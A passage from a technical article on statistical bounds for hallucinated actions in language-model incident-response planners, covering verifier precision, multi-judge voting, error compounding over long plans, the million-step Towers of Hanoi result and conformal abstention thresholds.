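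As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, so the probability of selecting a hallucinated action eventually depends on the mix of good and hallucinated candidates at the highest scores. Even a verifier that is accurate on average can fail at those scores.

The ROC curve shows this graphically. It plots v against f for every possible acceptance threshold. At the origin, the threshold is so high that nothing passes. As the threshold falls, v rises in proportion to the density of good candidates at that score and f in proportion to the density of hallucinated ones, so the slope of the curve is the ratio of the two densities. Call the slope at the origin r. As N grows, the probability that the planner selects a hallucinated action approaches

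h / (h + (1 − h)r).

This is the earlier limit with v/f replaced by r. If h is above zero, the limit is zero only when r is infinite, meaning that the ratio of hallucinated to good candidates approaches zero towards the top of the scale.

The value of r depends on the tails of the verifier's error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The table compares four cases with h = 0.5. Good candidates score one unit higher on average than hallucinated ones. In the first three cases, the two score distributions have the same shape and spread.

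| Distribution of the scores | r | Hallucinated share as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Infinite | 0% |
| Exponential tails, standard deviation 1 | 4.1 | 20% |
| Heavy tails that shrink as a power of the score | 1 | 50% |
| Normal, with a wider spread for hallucinated candidates | 0 | 100% |

If the verifier's errors are normally distributed with the same spread for good and hallucinated candidates, the probability of selecting a hallucinated action falls slowly toward zero as the number of candidates grows. Very high scores are so rare that, with enough candidates, the good ones' one-unit advantage means the top score almost always belongs to one of them. With a standard deviation of 1, the planner selects a hallucinated action about 17% of the time with 10 candidates, 6% with 100, 3% with 1,000 and 0.6% with a million. The chance that all 10 candidates are hallucinated is only 0.1%,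 so almost all of the 17% comes from choosing a hallucinated action when a good one was available.

With exponential tails, the density ratio is the same at every high score, so more candidates cannot reduce the hallucinated share below 20%. If the tails are heavy, a few very large errors outweigh the one-unit advantage. Adding a few candidates still helps, but as N grows the planner ends up doing no better than picking one candidate at random.

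Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the last case in the table, where selection ends up worse than random. If the average scores differ by d and the standard deviations are σ_bad and σ_good, with σ_bad larger, the best hallucinated candidate catches up with the best good one at roughly

N = exp(d² / (2(σ_bad − σ_good)²)).

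With d = 1, standard deviations of 1.5 and 1 give about 7 candidates, and deviations of 1.25 and 1 give about 3,000. A test with small N may therefore miss a modest difference in spread.

They then checked real scores from reward models, which are trained to rate outputs. The data covered 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generating model, with 10,000 answers each. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as N grew.

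Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop sampling before extra candidates do harm. Their method needs no labels. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average belongs to the correct answers. It stops sampling when the distribution with the lower average has the wider spread and N has passed the estimated crossover. This saved samples and improved accuracy where extra candidates were harmful. But the method would not detect a verifier that consistently scores hallucinated actions higher than good ones.

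The incident planner gives its best score to the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery. Suppose a recovery has six stages, the model proposes a useful action half the time, and each candidate gets one rollout. A useful candidate leaves five stages, so its rollout takes at least 6 actions in total. A hallucinated candidate leaves all six, so its rollout takes at least 7. With a perfect simulator and enough candidates, the planner will find a 6-action rollout and select a useful action.

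Suppose the simulator wrongly gives each hallucinated candidate a 1% chance of completing two stages at once. A hallucinated candidate's shortest possible rollout is then 5 actions, which no useful candidate can match. About 1 in 1,600 hallucinated candidates gets a rollout this short. These rollouts have little effect with 15 candidates, but as the number of candidates N grows without limit, the planner selects a hallucinated action almost every time. The condition in the NDSS proof rules this out.

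A related problem, which James Smith and Robert Winkler called the optimizer's curse in 2006, affects the predicted recovery time. If someone picks the option with the best of several noisy estimates, that estimate is too optimistic on average, even if each estimate was unbiased before the selection.

For example, suppose all candidates are equally good, and each gets three rollouts with a standard deviation of 3 actions per rollout. The shortest average among 3 candidates is about 1.5 actions too short, and among 15 it is about 3 actions too short. Choosing that candidate does no harm because they are all equally good, but recovery will tend to take longer than the planner predicted. The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average across candidates, with noisier estimates shrunk more. Re-estimating the selected candidate's recovery time from a fresh set of rollouts also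 removes the error caused by selection, but not any bias in the simulator.

A verifier can also learn to take the other candidates into account. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained one to score all the answers to a maths problem together. Its confidence in the selected answer was closer to the actual success rate than the confidence of verifiers that scored each answer separately. With 64 candidates for problems from the AMC12, a school competition, it selected a correct answer 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best of the separate verifiers. The advantage was consistent only with 16 or more candidates, and the method needs access to the generating model's internal activations.

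### When more judges help

If one judge makes mistakes, a planner can use several and accept a candidate when most of them approve it. With independent judges at h = 0.9, v = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this reduces the hallucinated share of accepted actions from 50% with one judge to 21% with three and 0.8% with nine.

But judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar therefore gives each candidate its own probability q that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. A majority vote of many judges accepts nearly every candidate with q above one half and rejects nearly every candidate with q below it. The vote removes random variation between judges but not the mistakes that most judges share.

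Write v_k and f_k for the true-positive and false-positive rates of a majority of k judges. The hallucinated share in the limit depends on the verifier only through f/v, so using k judges instead of one makes it worse exactly when

f_k / f_1 > v_k / v_1.

More judges hurt if they increase the acceptance of hallucinated candidates by a larger factor than the acceptance of good ones. A higher false-positive rate alone does not mean that more judges hurt, as two of Iyengar's examples show. In both, h is 0.6, and 60% of the hallucinated candidates convince three quarters of the judges while the rest convince 5%. A large panel therefore raises the false-positive rate f from 0.47 to 0.6.

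- If 90% of the good candidates convince every judge and the rest convince none, v stays at 0.9. The hallucinated share rises from 44% to 50%.
- If each good candidate convinces 60% of the judges, v rises from 0.6 to 1. The hallucinated share falls from 54% to 47%, although f is higher.

Iyengar also measured both rates, using stored verdicts from eight judge models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with each call going to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a factor of 1.052) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers (a factor of 1.026). Nine calls lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the overall success rate barely changed. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer, and no majority vote among these judges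 can filter out such widely shared mistakes.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same judges were more useful. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct answers than a single call. The success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

A forecast based on average judge accuracy would have put those gains at 3.7 and 10 points. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, which averaging v and f over all questions hides. As with h, using these rates in a bound requires measuring how they vary between cases. Finding out whether judges share mistakes also requires labelled mistakes, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the judges are all right or all wrong.

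### Using extra candidates to afford a stricter check

Extra candidates don't improve the precision of a fixed verifier, but they make it possible to use a stricter one. A high acceptance threshold rejects many good actions, which matters less when there are more to choose from.

Iyengar tested this on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to estimate the probability that a software fix is correct. With one attempt, accepting the fix only if the estimate exceeded 0.5 reduced the share of resolved bugs from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check discarded some correct fixes and there was no other attempt to use instead. Among the fixed-threshold policies, the best was no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, choosing the fix with the highest estimate did better than any of the fixed thresholds.

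This was part of a larger comparison of seven benchmarks and six kinds of verifier, including unit tests, majority votes, judge models and reward models. For each decision, Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small labelled pilot to estimate how difficulty and verifier errors vary, then chooses the number of candidates, the generating models and the amount of checking. On tasks outside the pilot, its success rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always asking nine judges, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Treating errors as independent increased the average loss on MATH from 0.54 to 1.69 points.

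No selection method was best on every benchmark. Choosing answers by a score that combines many weak verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43% accuracy, lower than a single judge call.

These results support measuring the verifier on the task at hand, but they don't bound failures. SPLIT has a formal guarantee, but with 70 pilot tasks and 70 test tasks, that guarantee allows a loss of at least 60 percentage points, so the small losses are only an experimental finding about these benchmarks.

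### Verifiers that accept only correct results

If f is zero, every accepted candidate is good, and the success probability becomes

1 − (1 − (1 − h)v)^N.

This goes to 1 for any h below 1, as long as the verifier accepts some of the good candidates. In this case, more candidates can make the failure probability for a single incident arbitrarily small. Rejecting good candidates only increases the number of candidates needed. At h = 0.9, a 99% chance of success takes 44 candidates if the verifier accepts every good one, 49 if it accepts 90% of them, and 90 if it accepts half.

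Proof checkers come closest to this ideal. These programs, such as Lean, accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) treats the proof checker as exact and defines success as reaching a checked proof within a fixed number of steps. An exact checker rejects every false proof, so a language model that is usually wrong can still be a useful prover. The remaining question is how likely the search is to find a proof within the step limit.

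The false-positive rate doesn't have to be zero. Iyengar shows that an imperfect verifier lowers the success probability by at most N × h × f compared with one that accepts the same good candidates and no bad ones. With 1,000 candidates and f at one in a million, the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points. With ten candidates and f = 0.1, the bound is close to 1 for a hard incident, so it guarantees almost nothing.

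A proof checker establishes that a proof matches a formal statement, not that the statement expresses what someone wanted. Suppose an operator asks for a firewall configuration that cuts the attacker off, but the formal statement only requires it to block one address. A configuration can provably meet this requirement and still let the attacker connect from another address. If the statement accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion can be proved from them, and the checker will accept the proof.

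For the operator's actual goal, f is then the probability that a hallucinated action still satisfies the formal statement, which can be large. Sampling more candidates does not help, because the error is the same for every candidate. The zero in the formula applies only after someone has compared the statement with the goal and with the real network.

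## Extending the bound from one action to a whole plan

The bounds so far concern a single decision, but the incident planner makes one decision for every action in its plan. A limit of 1% per action is therefore not a limit of 1% for the plan. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a plan of T actions, each with at most probability α of being hallucinated,

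P(at least one action is hallucinated) ≤ T × α.

Hammar and colleagues measured an average recovery time of about 13 actions. With α = 1%, the union bound gives a plan of that length at most a 13% chance of containing a hallucinated action. This bound holds however the failures depend on each other. Assuming they are independent would lower it only to 12.2%. If the failures are all concentrated in the same few plans, the true probability could be as low as 1%.

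To keep the probability of any hallucinated action in a 13-action plan to at most 1%, each action can have a probability of at most 1%/13, or about 0.077%, of being hallucinated. With h = 0.377 and perfect selection, that requires eight candidates per decision instead of five. A plan of 130 actions requires ten, and one of 1,300 requires thirteen. The risk from an unlucky sample of labels does not multiply by 13, because every decision uses the same estimate of h.

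The length of a plan is usually unknown in advance, but the average length is enough to bound the probability that a plan contains a hallucinated action. If each decision has at most probability α of producing one, whatever happened before it, the expected number of hallucinated actions is at most α times the average length. The probability of at least one is therefore also at most α times the average length.

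A longer plan needs this little extra computation only while selection is sound. Because of the precision ceiling, a verifier with v = 0.9 and f = 0.1 leaves 4.5% of selected actions hallucinated at h = 0.3, however many candidates there are. Over 13 independent decisions, the chance of selecting at least one hallucinated action is 45%.

Repeated checks can lower the bound. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a planner that accepts a candidate only if several checks all accept it. Here each check divides the odds that an accepted candidate is bad by nine. Three checks reduce the hallucinated share to 0.06% and the bound for 13 actions to 0.8%, and the planner needs about two candidates per action. But the checks must err independently on the same bad action, and judge models often do not.

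### Multiplying success rates

A common shortcut for estimating a plan's chance of success is to multiply the success rates of its steps. Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each using the previous result. The model got a step wrong 4.9% of the time, so the forecast success rate was 0.951^16, or 44.8%. It completed 51 of 100 chains, and chance could explain the difference. But the error rate varied sharply between states, and a single rate did not describe the results when they sampled the same step repeatedly.

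In agent tasks, the product can be clearly inaccurate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in the household game ALFWorld, successes clustered in the same games, and the product understated the reliability of the whole run at every length beyond a few steps. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding a useful null model but not an established law, and describes outcomes as split between runs that go well and runs that go completely off course.

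Clustering like this makes the product too pessimistic. Suppose the hallucination rate is 10% per action in a tenth of incidents and zero in the rest. The average rate is 1%, but only 7.5% of 13-action plans contain a hallucinated action. Someone who needs a guarantee should use the union bound, which doesn't require knowing how the failures cluster.

### When the predicted state is wrong

The incident planner works from predicted states, so it can choose an action that is best for the predicted state but useless in the real one, such as restoring a server that still contains the malware.

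Even with a perfect simulator, a plan can continue from a state that did not occur. For example, if a malware scan succeeds 70% of the time, the planner samples one outcome from the simulator and continues from there, while the real scan's outcome is drawn independently. The two agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. In the other 42% of cases, the rest of the plan starts from the wrong state.

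The union bound can cover these errors if a wrong predicted state also counts as a failure. The bound on each step then only has to hold when everything before it went right, since otherwise the plan has already failed. If each state prediction is wrong 1% of the time, 13 predictions add 13 percentage points to the bound for the whole plan. Raising the number of candidates from five to eight doesn't reduce those 13 points.

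A better remedy is to carry out one action, observe the result, and plan the next action from the observed state. The operator must wait for the planner between actions, but errors in the predicted state no longer carry over from one decision to the next. They still affect the rollouts, and observations can also be wrong.

### Sampling whole plans

A planner can also sample complete plans and check each one as a whole. Soh and Lim analyse this approach for robots, but their proofs apply to other planners. A plan is valid here if it reaches the goal within T actions without breaking a constraint, and hallucinated otherwise.

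Long plans run into what Soh and Lim call the horizon barrier. Suppose the goal is still reachable in the actions that remain. An action makes progress if it keeps the goal reachable in one action fewer. Let γ be an upper limit on the probability that a sampled action does this, in any state from which the goal is still reachable in time. A valid plan needs such an action at every step. Its probability is the product of T conditional probabilities, none above γ, so

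P(a sampled plan is valid) ≤ γ^T.

At γ = 0.95 and T = 50, this is about 7.7%.

The barrier is much lower when there are spare steps. Suppose a job needs 50 useful actions, and the model's actions are useful 95% of the time and otherwise waste a step without doing harm. With exactly 50 steps available, the model succeeds 7.7% of the time. With 60 steps, it can waste ten and still finish, so it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. In Soh and Lim's terms, a wasted step still counts as progress as long as the goal remains reachable in time, so γ can equal 1 early on. Spare steps do not help with irreversible mistakes, such as wiping the only copy of the evidence.

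### How many tries the verifier allows

Suppose the planner samples one plan at a time, outputs the first one that the verifier accepts, and abstains if the verifier rejects all of the first q plans. Let ρ_j be the probability that the jth plan is valid, given that the planner reaches try j. The verifier accepts an invalid plan with probability at most f and a valid one with probability at least v.

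For the planner to output a bad plan in try j, it has to reach that try, sample an invalid plan, and accept it. The probability of this is at most P(reach try j) × (1 − ρ_j) × f. Adding up over all tries gives the first bound:

P(output is hallucinated) ≤ f × Σ P(reach try j)(1 − ρ_j) ≤ q × f.

For the second bound, note that each try ends the search with probability at least vρ_j, because a valid plan may come up and pass. The search therefore continues with probability at most 1 − vρ_j, and

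P(planner abstains) ≤ (1 − vρ_1)(1 − vρ_2) … (1 − vρ_q).

More tries make abstention less likely but raise the bound on hallucination, q × f. With f = 0.001 and a 1% limit on hallucination, this simple bound allows ten tries. To keep abstention below 5% in ten tries at v = 0.9, each plan must be valid with probability at least about 0.29. For a 13-action plan without slack, γ must then be at least 0.91, and for a 50-action plan at least 0.975.

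The product q × f is an upper bound and not a prediction, because it treats every try as if the planner reached it and sampled an invalid plan. In the example with ρ = 0.29, the planner usually stops after three or four tries, and the actual probability of a hallucinated output is about 0.26%. It would stay below 0.28% even with unlimited tries. Soh and Lim's sharper bound, the sum in the first formula, counts only the invalid plans that the planner is expected to check, but using it requires a reliable lower limit on ρ_j.

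The table shows what happens as plans get longer, assuming γ = 0.95, v = 0.9, f = 0.001 and the highest validity that the horizon barrier allows. The number of tries is the smallest that keeps the bound on abstention below 5%.

| Actions in the plan | Chance that a sampled plan is valid | Tries | Simple bound on hallucination | Actual probability of a hallucinated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 51% | 5 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
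| 50 | 7.7% | 42 | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.59% | 561 | 56% | 15% |
| 200 | 0.0035% | About 95,000 | Over 100% | 97% |

At 50 actions, the simple bound is about three times too high. At 200, it guarantees nothing, and the planner fails almost every time. Valid plans of that length are so rare that nearly every plan the verifier accepts is invalid, even though it accepts only one invalid plan in a thousand.

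### How quickly the proposals have to improve

The planner in the table samples from the same distribution on every try. A planner that learns from rejected plans can raise ρ_j, and Soh and Lim's growth theorem concerns how fast ρ_j must grow.

A valid output requires at least one valid proposal, so the probability of a valid output is at most ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_q. If the planner may hallucinate with probability α and abstain with probability β, this sum has to reach at least 1 − α − β. Suppose the first try is valid with probability at most γ^T. The theorem distinguishes two kinds of growth:

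- If ρ_j grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of tries, so that ρ_j ≤ ρ_1 j^p, the planner needs at least (1 + (p + 1)(1 − α − β)/γ^T)^(1/(p+1)) − 1 tries. This number grows exponentially with T.
- If ρ_j grows by a constant factor r > 1 with each try until it reaches 1, a number of tries proportional to ln(1/ρ_1) is enough to control abstention. If ρ_1 is of the order of γ^T, that number grows linearly with T.

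The next table applies the theorem with γ = 0.95, v = 0.9, α = 1% and β = 5%, again starting from a validity of γ^T.

| Validity of the proposals | 200 actions | 400 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | At least 26,800 tries | At least 765 million |
| Grows in proportion to the number of tries | At least 231 | At least 39,000 |
| Doubles with each try | 18 are enough | 33 are enough |

The false-positive rate f still limits the number of tries. Under the simple bound, keeping the probability of hallucination below 1% requires f to be at most 0.00056 for 18 tries and about 0.0003 for 33.

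Rejecting one finished plan does little to make the next one better. To get constant-factor growth, the planner has to use the reason for the rejection to exclude a whole family of plans. For example, if a plan fails because its second action wipes a drive that nobody has copied, every plan with the same first two actions fails too. If the planner can discard a share κ of the invalid probability without losing any valid plan, the validity rises from ρ to

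ρ / (1 − κ(1 − ρ)).

When valid plans are rare, discarding half of the invalid probability almost doubles ρ. Tree search applies this principle by building plans one action at a time, testing the partial plans, and extending only those that still look promising. However, a test that wrongly rejects a good beginning can do equally large damage, because it may remove every valid plan at once.

Intermediate checks turn one long plan into several short ones. At γ = 0.95, a planner needs on average about 28,500 attempts, or 5.7 million actions, to sample one valid 200-action plan. With a perfect check after every ten actions, each segment passes 60% of the time. The planner repeats only the failed segments, so it needs about 334 actions on average. If the check is imperfect, the union bound applies again, now over 20 segments.

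Zhao and colleagues calculated how often to check. If a check costs as much as c model calls and each step fails with probability ε, checking every m steps and repeating failed segments costs

(T/m) × (m + c) / (1 − ε)^m

on average. Frequent checks are expensive, but rare ones mean repeating long segments. At ε = 0.049 and c = 1, the best interval is about four steps. In their test on new 16-step chains, checking every four steps brought the success rate to 99 out of 100, at the cost of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16. The check was a short program that computed four steps at once, and few real tasks offer anything that reliable.

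### A false-positive rate that survives the search

Soh and Lim assume that the verifier accepts an invalid plan with probability at most f, whatever the plan and whatever the search has already tried. This assumption is much stronger than a low average error rate. Suppose a verifier always accepts plans that mention a certain security tool, and that such plans make up 0.1% of the invalid plans a model writes. Testing on random samples would give f = 0.001, but f is 1 for plans that mention the tool.

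The average is good enough for a planner that keeps sampling from the same distribution, because its invalid plans are like the ones in the test. A search guided by the verifier shifts the distribution towards plans that the verifier accepts, which include both valid plans and plans that exploit its errors. In the 200-action example, plans that exploit errors are about 30 times more common than valid ones at the start. If the search makes both kinds more common at the same rate, it will reach an accepted plan quickly, but that plan will be hallucinated 97% of the time.

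So feedback has to raise the share of *valid* plans, not just the share of accepted ones. Rejecting plans for a known reason, such as a violated constraint, can do this, but following a judge model's score may not. Estimating f for such a planner requires labeled plans from the late stages of the search, as does setting acceptance thresholds from calibration data. A final check that never guides the search is also less exposed to the problem, as long as its errors differ from those of the check that guides the search.

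### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that per-step errors need not ruin a long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and made every move correctly.

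Each call to the model produced only one move and the resulting position. The system then repeated the call until one answer had k more votes than any other. Suppose the model is right with probability p and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has k more votes than the loser, so the two sequences differ in probability by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. The right answer therefore wins with probability

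p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the probability of s correct steps in a row is this expression raised to the power s.

Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for responses of normal length. At that rate, a single vote per step has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. A margin of two votes succeeds 35% of the time, and the margin of three that they used succeeds 99.9% of the time. A task a thousand times longer would need a margin only one vote larger. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that samples one step at a time and never learns whether an answer was right can avoid some growth of this kind.

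Besides using voting, the system gave the model a complete strategy in the prompt: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model therefore had a small, well-defined task at each step. The known strategy also let the researchers measure p in advance, since they could compute the right answer for any position, and it made votes easy to count, because correct answers match exactly. Although a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues chose it to study how reliably a model executes a plan, not whether it can find one.

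They also discarded any response that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. These long responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they mattered for errors that repeat on the same step. If every step had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. Without the filter, both were wrong on far more steps. Discarding the suspicious responses removed many of these cases.

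One step still needed 18 votes. In the wrong responses the paper prints for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but the step shows how the formula could fail. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one at even a single step, extra votes raise the chance of failure. With p = 0.4, voting to a margin of three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and voting to a margin of ten does so less than 2% of the time.

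Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces have to change places. They again supplied the strategy and had the model o4-mini take one step per call, with a winning margin of three votes. The success rate was 76% for n = 11, 16% for n = 12 and zero for n = 13, which takes only 195 moves. The model made almost no errors on most steps, but from n = 12 on, it was wrong more than half the time on a few.

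Their remedy is to give the model more context when the first votes disagree. The model writes out eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and the system counts what these sequences imply for the current move. A mistake may become visible a few moves later, and the model can then correct it. This raised the success rates to 100%, 56% and 76%. The system would still miss an error if all the first votes agreed on the wrong move. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so combining votes from several models might also help.

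The million-step run is also a single success. If every step had the same small chance of error, zero errors in 1,048,575 steps would show with 95% confidence that this chance is below about 3 in a million. At that limit, a second run of the same length would have only a 5% chance of being completed. The stronger figure of 99.9% depends on the voting formula and its assumption that no step is much harder than the others.

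An incident planner has few of the advantages of this setting. Nobody supplies the right sequence of actions, two useful actions rarely have identical wording, and the model cannot compute the exact state of the network after each step. Meyerson and colleagues say the main open question is how to find a good decomposition. In a first experiment, they had the model split up multiplication problems itself and vote on each split. It solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

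## Letting the planner abstain and ask for outside evidence

If every candidate is hallucinated, a planner can only avoid a hallucinated action by selecting none of them. Hammar and colleagues added this option in their February 2026 paper. At each decision, their planner works as follows:

1. Generate N candidate actions.
2. Let the language model predict how much time would remain after each one.
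3. Measure how closely the N predictions agree.
4. If the agreement is above a threshold γ, select the candidate with the shortest predicted time.
5. Otherwise abstain. Collect feedback on the candidate that would have won, by testing it in a digital twin of the network or asking an expert. Add the feedback to the prompt and return to step 1.

The idea behind the threshold is that a model that contradicts itself is more likely to be hallucinating.

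### Measuring agreement

Write T_i for the predicted time remaining after candidate i, and T̄ for the average of the N predictions. The agreement is

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ (T_i − T̄)²).

The sum divided by N is the variance of the predictions, so λ is 1 when they are all equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. The constant β sets how quickly λ falls. Hammar and colleagues use β = 0.9, N = 3 and γ = 0.9. With these values, the planner acts only if the shortest and longest predictions differ by no more than about 0.8 of an action.

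| Predicted actions remaining | Agreement | Decision at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 1 | Act |
| 5, 5.33, 5.67 | 0.94 | Act |
| 5, 6, 6 | 0.82 | Abstain |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.55 | Abstain |

The last row is the paper's example of three effective actions with similar predictions. The planner would abstain even in this case at the threshold used in the experiments.

The third row is more troubling because an accurate simulator should predict it when one candidate is useful and two are useless. The original planner would pick the useful candidate, but the new planner abstains. Suppose useful actions always save one step, hallucinated actions save none, and the simulator is perfect. The new planner then acts only when its three candidates are all useful or all hallucinated. At h = 0.377, it acts on 30% of first attempts, and 18% of those actions are hallucinated. The original planner always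 acts, and it selects a hallucinated action only 5.4% of the time.

So agreement between predictions is a useful signal only if the model's predictions scatter more for hallucinated actions than for good ones. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer could change with a better simulator.

### Setting the threshold from ranks

Hammar and colleagues chose γ using conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples without assuming a particular distribution of scores. They collected 100 sets of candidates in which the action the planner would select was hallucinated. They looked for a threshold that a new set of this kind would pass at most 5% of the time.

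Sort the 100 agreement values. If the new set comes from the same distribution as the others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined ranking. Now use the kth smallest calibration value as the threshold. The new value exceeds it only from positions k + 1 to 101, which has probability

(101 − k)/101.

This is at most 0.05 if k is at least 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest value, and the planner acts with probability 5/101, or 4.95%. Ties between values only make the guarantee more conservative, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) explains for the same rank argument.

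For n calibration sets and a limit κ, k = (n + 1)(1 − κ), rounded up. If k is larger than n, no calibration value is high enough and the planner must always abstain. A limit of 5% therefore needs at least 19 sets, 1% needs at least 99, and one in a million needs at least 999,999.

The 4.95% is an average over all possible calibration samples. If the values have no ties, about 44% of samples of 100 give a threshold that lets through more than 5% of hallucinated selections, and one in twenty gives a threshold that lets through more than 8.9%. Using the 99th smallest value as the threshold instead gives at least 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

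If five or more of the 100 calibration sets have perfect agreement (λ = 1), the planner never acts, because the 96th smallest value is then 1 and λ cannot exceed 1. In the earlier example with a perfect simulator, every hallucinated selection comes from a set with λ = 1, so the guarantee would hold only because the planner always abstains.

### From the 5% limit to the actions taken

Hammar and colleagues describe κ as an upper bound on the hallucination probability. But all their calibration sets are cases in which the selected action was hallucinated, so the proof bounds

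P(planner acts | selected action is hallucinated) ≤ κ.

An operator who receives an action wants to know the reverse, the probability that it is hallucinated given that the planner acted. Let b be the share of selections that are hallucinated, before the agreement check, and g the probability that a good selection passes the check. If hallucinated selections pass with probability κ, Bayes' rule gives

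P(selected action is hallucinated | planner acts) = bκ / (bκ + (1 − b)g).

The table compares two cases with κ = 5%.

| | Mostly good selections | Mostly hallucinated selections |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated selections (b) | 30% | 90% |
| Good selections that pass (g) | 60% | 20% |
| Planner acts | 43.5% | 6.5% |
| Planner acts and the action is hallucinated | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Hallucinated share of actions taken | 3.4% | 69% |

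Both columns meet the proof's 5% limit. In the second column, good selections are so rare, and pass so seldom, that most selections that pass are hallucinated. The formula is the same as the one for the precision ceiling, with κ as the false-positive rate and g as the true-positive rate.

The fourth row is never above κ, so the proof guarantees that at most 5% of first attempts end in a hallucinated action. This would be enough if the planner stopped whenever it abstained, but it keeps generating until a set passes. If feedback changed nothing and each round were a fresh draw, the planner would eventually act on every decision, and in the second column 69% of those actions would be hallucinated.

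The benefit of abstaining therefore depends on how much the feedback lowers b. If feedback lowered b from 90% to 50% in the second round and to 10% in every later round, with g still at 20%, only 9% of decisions would end in a hallucinated action.

### Calibrating the actions taken directly

Conformal abstention predates this planner. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used it to decide when a model should say "I don't know", with a guarantee on the rate of hallucinated answers. Limiting how often errors get through doesn't establish how accurate the given answers are. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), the best method tested averaged 75.0% accuracy on the questions it answered across six datasets.

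A developer can bound the error rate among accepted cases directly by labelling both good and bad cases. For a threshold fixed in advance, the developer counts the errors among the calibration cases that pass, then calculates the exact binomial upper limit. The number of *accepted* cases determines how tight this limit can be. For a developer choosing among ten thresholds with 90% confidence overall, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) calculates that certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes at least 44 accepted cases, and 20% takes at least 21, even with no errors. If a planner acts on only 6.5% of its decisions, as in the second column above, the developer would need to label about 680 decisions to get 44 accepted ones.

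Choosing the most lenient threshold at which the observed error rate looks low enough can fail to control the true error rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to a published rule of this kind. The error rate among accepted cases can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, so a lucky run of correct cases can make a bad threshold look safe. Small calibration errors also grow when few cases are accepted. If errors exceed their allowance by β per case on average, and a share r of cases is accepted, the error rate among accepted cases exceeds its target by β/r. With β = 0.01 and r = 0.065, the excess is about 15 percentage points.

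The same division appears in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Three language models debate a question for up to four rounds, and the system acts once similar past cases suggest the current answer is reliable enough. The main theorem limits the probability that the system both acts and is wrong. Part of this limit, δ, allows for an unlucky calibration sample. To convert the limit into an error rate among the answers acted on, the paper divides δ by the share of cases on which the system acts. With δ = 0.03, this term is 4 percentage points if the system acts 77% of the time, and 46 points if it acts 6.5% of the time.

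### Robots that ask for help

Robotics has a related approach that covers a whole plan at once. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model scores every action on a list, and the robot keeps those that score above a threshold. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several.

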